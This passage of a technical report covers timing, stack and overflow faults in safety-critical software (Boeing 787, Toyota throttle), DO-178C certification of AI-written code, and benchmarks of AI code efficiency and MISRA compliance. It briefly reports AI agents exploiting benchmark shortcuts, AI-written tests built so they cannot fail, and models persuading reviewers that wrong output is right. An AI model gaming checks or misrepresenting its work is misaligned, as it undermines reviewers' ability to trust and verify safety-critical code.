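- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the counter reaches its limit after 248.55 days.

At the next tick, such a counter typically jumps to −2,147,483,648, and a program that uses it to measure elapsed time can calculate a nonsensical value. This reading of the FAA's figure is likely but not certain, because an unsigned 32-bit counter, which has no negative values and so counts twice as high, would last just as long if it ticked every 5 milliseconds.

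An ordinary test would not find this fault, because the unit works correctly for the first eight months and restarting it resets the counter. The "rule of three" does not help either, because it assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, while this unit cannot fail this way on day 100 but is certain to on day 249. Having four units gives no protection, because identical counters that start together overflow at the same time.

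Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, though the FAA's account does not describe the test. Engineers can test for this kind of fault in minutes by starting the counter close to its limit, but they have to think of doing so.

A sound analyzer that checks for arithmetic overflow, such as Astrée, should raise an alarm about a counter that can only increase. An engineer might dismiss the alarm by specifying that the unit never runs for more than 30 days at a time. The analyzer could then prove that the counter never overflows, but the proof would not apply to an aircraft that stayed powered for longer. WCET analysis and stack analysis would not reveal the fault, because updating the counter takes the same time and memory whatever its value.

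Boeing reported the cause, which is undisputed, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required airlines to install new software that corrects the counter. The FAA estimated that this would take five hours of work on each of 55 US aircraft. Until the new software was installed, airlines switched the power off every 120 days. This interval allowed for one missed shutdown, since the aircraft would still reach the next after 240 days.

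### What NASA found in Toyota's throttle software

In 2010, after many drivers complained that their Toyotas accelerated unintentionally, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to examine the cars' electronic throttle control. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focuses on the 2005 Camry, whose software has more than 280,000 lines of code.

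Toyota had checked the software's timing only by measurement, according to the software appendix to NASA's report. A task that ran every millisecond was supposed to take about 100 microseconds, but Toyota had no documented proof that tasks met such limits. At engine speeds of 5,000 revolutions per minute or more, the main processor was idle less than 20% of the time.

At NASA's request, Toyota spent an hour at each of three engine speeds recording the timing of a task that ran every 4 milliseconds. NASA fitted statistical distributions to the results and found practically no chance that the task would have to wait more than 4 milliseconds.

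A one-hour test is weak evidence for a fleet that, by NASA's estimate, drove about a billion hours a year. Even if every run in the test was on time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that late runs are at least 20 minutes apart on average. NASA also miscalculated the probability of a 4-millisecond wait. The extreme value distribution it fitted has a maximum of about 1.24 milliseconds, so the probability under that distribution is zero, but NASA applied the formula outside its valid range and printed a result that cannot be a probability. Even the correct answer of zero covers only the code paths that ran during that hour.

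NASA also used aiT to calculate WCET bounds for a sample of functions. Toyota's custom processor was a trade secret, so NASA chose the closest standard model and allowed for an error of 20%. Every sampled function needed manual annotations before it could be analysed. Every bound was less than 10% of the time between runs, but each covered a single task running without interruption. NASA obtained no bound for one function that ran every millisecond, because it was recursive.

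Recursion also prevented a complete stack analysis. Toyota's tool calculated a maximum stack use of 1,688 bytes, but according to its manual, the tool could not account for recursion. Toyota allocated 4,096 bytes to leave a margin. It told NASA that it had chosen to use recursion so that it could reuse existing code without retesting it, and that a function could recurse no more than once on any path. NASA traced one of the three places where recursion occurred and found two levels, which Toyota confirmed.

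The processor had no memory protection to detect a stack overflow. Toyota assumed that an overflow would eventually cause a reset, so it took the absence of resets in testing as evidence that the stack was large enough.

NASA found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself, and thought the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings that drivers had described. It added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". The Transportation Secretary was less careful in public, declaring that unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas had no electronic cause, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

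### Barr's testimony and the disputed crash

Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, later spent about 18 months examining the code with a team, as an expert for people suing Toyota. In 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma case about a crash involving a 2005 Camry. In his slides from that trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr put the maximum stack use at 94%, which would leave about 250 bytes free, before allowing for recursion. Toyota's figure was 1,688 bytes, or 41% of the stack.

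Barr attributes the difference to Toyota's calculation, which left out some calls through function pointers, about 350 library and assembly-language functions, and the stack space the operating system uses when it switches between tasks.

| Question | NASA, 2011 | Barr, 2013 | Toyota |
|---|---|---|---|
| How full can the stack get? | 41%, from Toyota's tool, excluding recursion | 94%, excluding recursion | 41%, with the rest as a margin for recursion |
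| Is the recursion dangerous? | Unclear, because some of it remained unanalysed | Yes, it could overflow the stack | No, it is limited to one repetition on any path |
| Did software cause unintended acceleration? | No proof, but not ruled out | Yes, and more likely than not in this crash | All software has bugs, and what matters is whether a bug is an important one |

Barr argues that an overflow could corrupt the operating system's records of which tasks should run, and so stop a task permanently. The most important task, "Task X", calculated how far to open the throttle and contained most of the fail-safes. If it stopped, another task would keep holding the throttle at the last calculated position, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

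Tests on real cars support this part of the argument. In one test, Task X stopped in a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour. The car accelerated to more than 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The software had a watchdog, a timer that resets the processor if the software stops signalling it. But 15 of the program's 24 tasks each stopped in at least one test without any fail-safe detecting it. If Task X stopped while the driver was braking, the fail-safe acted only after the driver had fully released the brake.

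These tests show what can happen after a task stops, but they do not show that an overflow ever stopped a task on the road. Barr acknowledged that identifying the specific defect with complete certainty was impossible, because restarting the car erased the evidence. The conclusion about the crash therefore rests partly on other evidence, such as a witness's account that the driver was braking and inspections that found no mechanical fault.

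The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded each $1.5 million in compensation, according to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The parties then settled (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). A news story reposted by Benjaminson (2014) reports that Toyota had asked the court in a separate federal case to exclude Barr's report, arguing that the plaintiffs were using it to introduce a new theory of the defect. An article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2016) disputes the technical basis of the Task X testimony. Its author reviewed the trial materials and discloses later work for several carmakers.

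A civil verdict means the jury thought the plaintiffs' explanation more likely than not, a much lower standard than reproducing a failure in the laboratory. The evidence that the software had weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence that one of them caused this crash.

More testing by Toyota would probably not have shown whether software was causing unintended acceleration. The company reported 35 million miles of system-level testing between 2005 and 2010, while US drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused all of those events, 35 million miles of testing would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including one.

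A complete stack analysis could have shown whether the stack could overflow, but Toyota would first have had to remove the recursion or prove a limit on its depth. NASA listed removing all recursion as a condition for automated timing analysis of the software.

### From individual cases to failure rates

These cases are known because something went wrong and engineers investigated it, so they do not show how often similar software fails. Even the Toyota complaints are a poor guide to that. From 2000 to 2010, the US regulator received 426,911 complaints about all makes of vehicle, and NASA identified 9,698 of them as reports of unintended acceleration. The number of these reports rose when the problem was in the news, and NASA found that drivers pressing the wrong pedal had caused some of the events. NASA warned that voluntary reports may not give accurate rates.

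Case reports also leave out the failures that analysis prevented. JPL's engineers protected several other locks on Pathfinder against priority inversion, but any resets this prevented left nothing to investigate. Case reports can therefore suggest which analyses are worth doing, but not how many failures those analyses prevent.

These three cases also cannot show whether AI-written code is more or less prone to such faults. That would require failure counts for comparable AI-written and human-written programs, along with how long each had been in use. Investigators would also need to know which code a model had written and what the software was doing when it failed. NASA found that Toyota's cars could not record the state of the software before an unintended acceleration. Without such records, a failure caused by AI-written code could easily go unrecognised, so a lack of reported cases would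 be weak evidence that the code is safe. Manufacturers that put AI-written code into their products could start recording code authorship and software state now.

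## What certification rules require of code and of the tools that write it

Before an aircraft can enter service, its manufacturer must satisfy an aviation authority that the software is safe. Butler and Finelli calculated that demonstrating the required reliability through testing alone would take far too long, so authorities also examine how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked the software.

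The main standard for this work is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes an equivalent as ED-12C. Neither is law, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognizes them in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA has a closely matching circular. A manufacturer may propose another method, but it must make the software equally safe, and EASA has to approve it. A manufacturer that follows DO-178C has to meet every objective for its software's level.

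### Software levels

Engineers assign the level according to the worst outcome that a software error could contribute to.

| Worst outcome | Software level | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | A | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | B | Decision coverage |
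| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | C | Statement coverage |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | D | None |
| No effect on safety | E | None |

A program's level can depend on the software it runs alongside, but not on its size or author. If a manufacturer cannot show that programs on the same computer are isolated from each other, all of them take the strictest level among them, according to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*. Isolation covers time as well as memory, so a program may use the shared processor only during its scheduled period. An AI-written program for logging maintenance data would therefore count as Level A if it could delay a Level A flight-control task.

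The requirements are much lighter at Level D. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that manufacturers do not have to submit source code or detailed design as evidence at this level, which makes it easier to use purchased software. A language model could write Level D software that passes its tests and gains approval without anyone reviewing the source code.

### Tracing code to requirements

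DO-178C normally expects two layers of software requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements describe how, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Engineers record which high-level requirement each low-level one serves, which code implements it and which tests check it. They must be able to trace these links down from the requirements, to check that each one is implemented and tested, and up from the code, to find any code that no requirement calls for.

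Suppose a language model writes code to read a sensor and adds a loop that retries a failed reading up to ten times. The output is still correct, so functional tests pass, but the retries lengthen the WCET. A reviewer who tries to trace the loop to a requirement finds none. The team then has to remove the loop or add a "derived" requirement, one that goes beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. According to Pothon, DO-178C requires the team to justify every derived requirement and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

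This check works only if the low-level requirements exist, and a developer who asks a model to turn a high-level requirement straight into code skips them. Pothon reports that DO-178C's supporting material advises against merging the two layers of requirements, a point European authorities raised because merging makes gaps between requirements and code harder to find. A team using a language model could avoid this by writing and reviewing the low-level requirements before asking for code.

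### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures which parts of the code ran during testing. Statement coverage means every statement ran at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to have come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) further requires tests to show that each condition within a decision affects the result by itself.

Only tests written from requirements count towards these coverage targets. If some code never runs in those tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Measuring coverage can therefore reveal unrequested features in AI-written code, unless the model also writes tests just to run every line.

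Full coverage is no evidence that code is fast enough. The following loop adds up the sensor readings that are both valid and recent:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (valid[i] && recent[i])
        total += reading[i];
```

One test with three readings can achieve full MC/DC. The first reading is valid and recent, the second is valid but old, and the third is recent but invalid. Every statement runs, both decisions come out true and false, and each condition changes its decision's result by itself. If each pass takes 20 cycles, the loop takes about 60 cycles in this test. But if `n` can reach 500 in service, the loop can take about 10,000 cycles. Good requirements-based testing would include a case with 500 readings, but coverage is 100% with or without it.

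Coverage tools can also distort timing. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) measured the Level B coverage of drone software, including automatically generated code, with a tool that inserted extra code to record what ran. The inserted code takes time to run, so engineers need to measure timing on a build without it.

### What DO-178C requires for time and memory

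DO-178C has an objective that source code be "accurate and consistent", and reviewers must check properties including stack use, worst-case timing, arithmetic overflow, resource contention and conflicts between interrupts. These checks cover the kinds of fault that affected Mars Pathfinder and the Boeing 787, but reviewers can still miss them. Boeing discovered the 787's counter overflow when airlines were already flying the aircraft.

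These items are in the source-code review partly for historical reasons. Pothon considers this acceptable for the period when programmers wrote much of their code in assembly language, but says that source code is no longer enough to assess time and memory. The committee that wrote DO-178C discussed moving the items to testing, but added only that engineers must consider the effects of the compiler, linker and hardware on the WCET, and that some objectives may need tests as well as reviews and analyses.

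DO-178C does not settle whether a manufacturer needs a WCET bound or may rely on an observed maximum. Its supporting material addresses whether timing measurements are sufficient, but Pothon finds that the revised answer adds no real information. AbsInt offers its static analyzer for meeting this objective, and Rapita Systems offers its measurement tool. The manufacturer's final summary for the authority must state the timing margins, including the WCET, but the authority still has to find out how the manufacturer obtained the WCET figure.

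The formal-methods supplement, DO-333, applies the same conditions no matter who wrote the code. It accepts an analysis as formal only if the analysis is sound. Its examples include WCET bounds and maximum stack use calculated by abstract interpretation. Such an analysis can satisfy some objectives without tests, but engineers still need tests for things like hardware faults and interrupt handling. A proof about source code applies to the executable only if they show that compilation preserves the property. According to AbsInt, DO-333 also warns that a formal method gives assurance only about what its model includes.

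Certification requires further evidence for processors with several cores because programs running on them compete for shared memory and caches. LDRA's *Continuous verification worst case execution time WCET analysis for avionics applications* reports that EASA's guidance AMC 20-193 has replaced CAST-32A, an earlier position paper by certification authorities. The FAA's counterpart is AC 20-193. The manufacturer has to identify how programs on different cores can delay each other, and show that each program has enough time when all of them run in the final configuration. A small edit to one program can change the timing of another, so the manufacturer may have to repeat much of this work after each revision.

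The car industry's main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, also scales its requirements to risk. Engineers assign a level from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. They must also estimate upper limits on the software's execution time and memory use. For each development tool, they consider whether it could introduce or miss an error and how likely they are to notice it. In the practice Zinovyeva and colleagues describe, developers must review each AI-written change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before they can commit it.

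### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence an authority requires before a manufacturer may rely on a tool's output without checking it separately. The rules are in DO-178C and its companion document, DO-330. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. Compilers and code generators can introduce errors (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025), but manufacturers commonly use compilers without qualifying them because they verify the resulting executable.

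When a tool needs qualification, the effort depends on its use and on the software level. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the aircraft software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: checks the software and could miss an error, and the team uses the result to drop other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
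| Criterion 3: checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an analyzer proves that a program never divides by zero. If the team uses this result only to replace a manual check for that error, criterion 3 applies. If the team also uses it to skip some robustness tests, criterion 2 applies. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several checks that act as successive filters, and that using a tool to skip tests removes one of them.

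A language model that writes aircraft software falls under criterion 1, and one that reviews code in place of an engineer falls under criterion 2 or 3. The analyzers that check stack use and execution time can be qualified even if the model that wrote the code cannot. AbsInt supplies qualification material for its own analyzers.

An AI model can also write the checking tool. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), the tools used to build another tool need qualification if the finished tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies their output, but not if the finished tool is at TQL-5. A company could therefore have a language model write a WCET analyzer for use under criterion 3 without qualifying the model. The company would still have to show that the analyzer meets its requirements in normal use,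 but that may not reveal a subtle error, such as the one that made Claude's loop-bound plugin certify a wrong bound.

### A qualified code generator and a language model

SCADE Suite KCG, a code generator from the engineering software company Ansys, shows what criterion 1 qualification involves. Engineers draw a control program as a diagram in the Scade language, and KCG translates it into C. Each element of the language has a precise mathematical meaning, so engineers can state what the correct C code must do and test whether KCG produces it. The same diagram and settings always give the same code. Ansys provides evidence for qualifying KCG at TQL-1, and that qualification lets a manufacturer omit many of its checks of the C code against the diagram.

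A project that uses KCG must still do the timing analysis, because KCG does not determine how long the code takes to run on a particular processor. However, KCG generates C without recursion or heap allocation, which makes execution time and memory use easier to bound.

A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, which often have several reasonable meanings, and the same prompt can produce different programs. A supplier could remove much of this variation by freezing the model and eliminating random choices from its output. But the model would still not meet TQL-1, because nobody could write a complete specification of the correct program for every possible prompt, or trace the model's behaviour to such a specification. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) concludes that qualification under DO-330 is "currently not feasible" for language models.

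A team could have a language model draft the Scade diagram and KCG generate the C code from it. Engineers would still have to review the diagram, which might not match the requirement. But KCG would limit the C code to patterns that analyzers can handle.

### Can AI-written code enter as an engineer's draft?

Supporters of using language models under the existing rules argue that it does not matter who or what wrote the code if the manufacturer meets every objective for the finished code. The rules already take this approach to code generators. According to Pothon, a manufacturer may use an unqualified generator because engineers verify its output, although the project's plans must state how the project will use the generator.

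EASA (2026) takes a similar position on AI in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators. It says that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that an organization relying on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Some researchers already build development processes on this basis. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) argues that AI-written avionics code has to pass the same coding-standard checks that DO-178C requires of other code. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) combines a language model with structured specifications, static analysis and repeated correction. In a case study of adaptive cruise control, the generated functions kept a safe distance and stayed within acceleration limits, even in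 emergencies. But the paper leaves mathematical guarantees and further real-world testing to future work, so it is only limited evidence that such code could pass certification.

Critics reply that meeting the same objectives may be weaker evidence when a model wrote the code. The standard's reviews and tests were developed for code written by people, who can usually explain their choices and write slowly enough for colleagues to keep up.

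If review and testing each miss 10% of errors, 1% get through when the two miss errors independently, and 10% get through when they miss the same ones. Ten times as much code with the same error rate would let through ten times as many errors, even if the reviewers stayed equally alert.

AI-written tests could cause this kind of overlap. In Seres's example, a model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it can never fail. Requirements can have the same problem when AI derives them from existing code. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) lists working out the code's intended function and writing requirements for it as a valuable use of AI. But such requirements may describe what the code already does, including its errors. Every line would then trace to a requirement, and the tests based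 on those requirements would pass.

At its higher levels, DO-178C requires independence for many objectives, so that one person's misunderstanding does not affect both the software and its verification. Pothon reports that the same person may write the low-level requirements and the code if somebody else writes the tests, or the requirements and the tests if somebody else writes the code. Using one model to write both the code and the tests would defeat the purpose of this rule, even in separate sessions. A second model might help, but the team would have to show that the two do not make the same mistakes, and in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different people often failed on the same inputs.

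Another difficulty is that the reasons for design choices are missing. A human engineer can often explain why a buffer holds 64 messages. A language model can also give an explanation when asked, but it may not be the real reason. Seres warns more generally that models can be very good at convincing users that wrong output is right. Seres proposes labeling everything that AI produces and tracking whether somebody has reviewed it. Seres's company, Astra Labs, sells software for this purpose, and the slides give no data to support the claim that the benefits offset the cost of the extra reviews.

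Reviewers may also become less careful as they approve page after page of plausible code. Charrier, who works for the operating-system supplier Wind River, says that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes, because AI's probabilistic output does not fit current qualification processes. EASA cautions that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that people may trust AI output too much. Its warning is about AI in aircraft operations but could also apply to code review.

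Supporters have a good reply on time and memory. A sound analyzer's bound is as reliable for the thousandth function as for the first, and convincing comments in the code do not affect it. Manufacturers can also limit how much code a model submits and reject anything an engineer cannot explain. An engineer who cannot find a reason for a 64-message buffer can calculate the required size and use that instead.

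Critics can answer that the analyzer's result still depends on loop bounds, input ranges and hardware settings that people have to check. No analyzer can establish that the requirements are right. The signed review records also do not show an authority how carefully each reviewer read the code.

The existing rules seem to allow AI-written code as a draft. For bounds on stack use and worst-case execution time (WCET), the evidence can be as strong as for human-written code if somebody independently checks the inputs to the analysis. The critics' case is stronger for reviews of requirements and design, where the evidence is largely an engineer's judgement. A hurried review there would not meet EASA's condition that verification be full and independent.

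### Where regulators stand in late 2026

Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have a rule specifically for conventional aircraft software written by AI, so DO-178C and DO-330 apply to this code as they do to any other. Most new proposals concern AI that runs inside a product, such as a system that recognizes runways in camera images.

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal classifies AI systems by their authority, initially limits how critical they may be, and does not allow them to keep learning in operation. These provisions suit a system that acts during a flight, but they do not address how to verify C code that a model wrote months earlier.

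The proposal may apply marginally to AI tools. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, it excludes AI verification tools that work without independent human checks, as well as systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The new framework would therefore offer no route to approval for an AI reviewer that replaces a human one. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work does not include that notice.

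EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation to the earlier guidance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) summarizes the proposal and says it also covers large language models. But the methods described in that summary assure an AI component through its training data and operating conditions, so they would not apply to ordinary code just because a language model wrote it.

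EASA treats AI tools as a separate task. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "trustworthy AI tools" alongside the rulemaking and the Concept Paper as work for 2024 to 2027. EASA's statement about independently verified output is therefore the closest it has come to a position on AI-written code, but it is a principle in a conference paper, not a binding rule.

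The FAA's documents have a similar gap. Its AI roadmap concerns the safety of AI in airborne and ground systems, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers the agency's own employees and contractors, and its cancellation date was March 2026. *BWB and AI* (2026), by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an AI-based aircraft design. JDA expects the agency to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing requirements, but this is JDA's reading of FAA policy, not an FAA decision.

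Standards bodies are working on rules for both AI in products and AI used as a development tool. EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aeronautical products that contain AI. In June 2026 they planned to publish it by the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling*, slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. According to the same slides, the draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix is more relevant than ED-324/ARP6983 to a language model that writes code, but TS 22440 is not an aviation standard, and a manufacturer could not assume that EASA or the FAA would accept it in place of DO-330.

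EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) describes 20 criteria for assessing standards from other industries. The criteria capture the aims of DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware, and the report recommends trying them on ISO 26262. A working group would compare a standard with the criteria and identify any gaps before the agencies decided whether to recognize the standard. The report does not envisage authorities using the criteria to approve individual products, so a manufacturer could not use them to get an exemption for its own AI-written code.

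## Experiments that measure the speed, memory use and rule compliance of AI-written code

Certification rules set the same objectives for AI-written code as for any other code, but they do not show how often AI-written code would meet them. Researchers have run many experiments on the speed of AI-written code, but fewer on its memory use and compliance with coding rules. Most published scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and most measurements cover typical runs, not the worst case.

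### Comparing AI-written programs with reference solutions

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of AI-generated code*, tested four coding tools. Two were from GitHub: Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, and Copilot Chat, which ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The other two were small open models from 2023, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

The tools wrote short Python programs for three collections of problems. Li and colleagues kept the programs that passed their functional tests. After a warm-up run, they ran each one ten times on a desktop computer, and they did the same with a reference solution. The table shows the share of correct programs that ran significantly slower than the reference.

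| Tool | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (974 problems) | EvalPerf (118 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 28% | 17% | 72% |
| CodeLlama | 13% | 16% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 32% | 14% | 77% |
| Copilot Chat | 33% | 47% | 75% |

Between 35% and 44% of the correct EvalPerf programs also used significantly more memory than the reference.

EvalPerf uses inputs that need a lot of computation, which makes inefficient code easier to detect. It has several reference solutions for each problem, and Li and colleagues chose the most efficient one, so the high percentages do not mean that most of the programs were slower than typical human code. The test for a significant difference also measures how consistently a program is slower, not by how much, so a program that took 1% longer in every run would count as significantly slower.

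Qodana, a pattern-based checker, flagged only 8% of Copilot Chat's correct MBPP programs for possible performance problems, the lowest rate of the four tools, although 47% of those programs ran slower than the reference.

Li and colleagues' example of finding a number's prime factors shows how much the number of loop passes can depend on the input. The human-written solution tries divisors only up to the square root of the number, while the AI-written versions may continue up to the number itself. For 1,000,000, DeepSeek-Coder's version needs only 15 passes, because the number shrinks quickly as the program divides out its factors of 2 and 5. For 1,000,003, which is prime, it needs 1,000,002 passes, and the human-written version needs 1,000. If the input could be any positive 32-bit signed integer, a WCET analysis of DeepSeek-Coder's version would have to allow for more than 2 billion passes.

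### Why average speed and complexity are not WCET bounds

Average run time depends on which inputs the testers choose. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) gives the example of a program that searches a text for a string by trying every position in turn. In random text, most attempts fail after a character or two, so searching 100,000 characters for a 1,000-character string takes a little over 100,000 comparisons. But if the text is all "a"s and the string is 999 "a"s followed by a "b", the program makes 1,000 comparisons at each of 99,001 positions, or about 99 million. The program would score well on a benchmark that used only random text.

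The same paper points out that benchmarks often stop a slow program at a time limit and record the limit as its run time. A program stuck in an infinite loop might then count as having taken 10 seconds, which makes the average too low.

Other benchmarks measure complexity, which describes how time or memory use grows with the size of the input, n. If a program's worst-case time complexity is O(n), its longest run time grows at most in proportion to n. If it is O(n²), doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the time.

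Complexity leaves out the constant factors and the processor, which a WCET bound has to include. Suppose one program takes up to 400n cycles to process n sensor readings, and another takes up to 5n². The first has the better complexity, but with 16 readings it can take 6,400 cycles, while the second takes at most 1,280. A controller that always handles 16 readings should use the second program, since the first has a lower bound only above 80 readings.

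*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could write Python programs with a requested time or memory complexity. The researchers estimated a program's complexity by running it on increasingly large inputs, measuring its time and memory use, and fitting curves to the results. These estimates matched human analysis in 84% of cases for time and 82% for memory.

DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, solved more than 70% of ordinary programming-contest problems but scored only 4.8% when it also had to meet a requested time complexity. The best scores were 6.5% for time and 5.6% for memory. A model gets credit for a problem only if it succeeds for every complexity class tested for it. The leading models all date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

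### Making existing software faster

In repository-level benchmarks, an AI agent has to speed up a large existing program without breaking it. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from changes that developers made to speed up open-source software. On average, the agents achieved less than 0.23 times the human expert's speedup. The agents had trouble finding the slow code, following execution across functions and keeping the program correct.

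An agent that changes nothing has a speedup of 1, so its score on this ratio is 0.25 for a task where the expert made the program four times as fast. A score of 0.23 therefore does not mean that the agent achieved 23% of the expert's improvement. The result dates from November 2025, and newer models may do much better.

More recent benchmarks try to measure improvements more carefully. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) uses hidden correctness tests and checks that each speedup is reproducible. It found that no combination of model and agent software was best on every workload, and changing the agent software could substantially change a model's results. It also audits how agents achieved their speedups, because some of the largest came from exploiting shortcuts in the benchmark.

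*SWE-Opt* (2026) reports that current repository-level benchmarks mostly measure run time and ignore memory use. It measures both, and counts a change only if the change is larger than the normal variation between repeated runs.

### Predicting the worst-case input

*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* tests whether a model can describe a program's worst-case inputs, which are the ones that make it do the most work. For example, the paper's version of quicksort does the most work on three numbers when they are already in ascending order.

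A program analysis tool can find such conditions by exploring the paths through a program, but the number of paths can double with each additional input. With 30 numbers to sort, there are about a billion paths. The researchers therefore gave models the conditions for several small input sizes and asked for the condition at a larger size, up to 30. An automatic solver checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the correct one.

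The test had 671 questions based on 20 Java programs. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, answered 88% correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4.1. A small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 10% to 41% after training that rewarded answers the solver accepted.

These results show that some models can extend a pattern from correct examples, but deriving the worst case from source code alone is a different task. Also, the path that performs the most operations may not take the longest on a particular processor.

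### Compliance with MISRA rules

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots to write C++ code that calculates checksums, which reveal whether data has changed in transmission. The prompt required full compliance with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of the MISRA C guidelines, and Umer checked the results with PC-lint Plus, a commercial tool.

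| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 |

None of the programs complied fully. DeepSeek's had the fewest violations but did not compile. Small choices can inflate the counts, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data.

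The programs broke 20 different rules, most of them about number types, unchanged variables not marked as constant, and unused code. None of the 20 limits how long a loop can run, how deep recursion can go or how much memory a program can request.

These violation counts are a poor guide to timing. ChatGPT and DeepSeek each wrote a function to compute a Fletcher-16 checksum, and DeepSeek's program had fewer violations but would be harder to analyze. ChatGPT's function accepts exactly 8 bytes, so an analyzer can determine that its loop repeats 8 times. DeepSeek's accepts any length that fits in a 32-bit number, up to about 4.3 billion bytes, so an analyzer needs a separate limit on the length to compute a useful WCET bound. Gemini's program stored its data in a standard container that normally uses heap memory, but none of its 32 reported violations concerned the heap.

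*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) reports a similar test in C, with six tools and more detailed prompts. In December 2025, each tool wrote three versions of a checksum program and three of an encoder that removes zero bytes from a message. The checksum programs averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations of MISRA C. The encoder, which has to manage pointers and a buffer of limited size, was harder.

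| Tool | Encoder versions that worked, out of 3 | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 2 (3 after a correction) | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 9.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2 | 9.7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 15.3 |

Öztop suggests that following coding rules may come at the expense of correct behaviour, since Claude's code had the fewest violations and the most failures. Three attempts per tool are too few to establish this, and code from the three tools with the most violations did not work more often than Gemini's. It is also unclear which models Öztop tested. The text names Gemini 3 Pro, for example, but the reference list gives Gemini 2.0 Flash.

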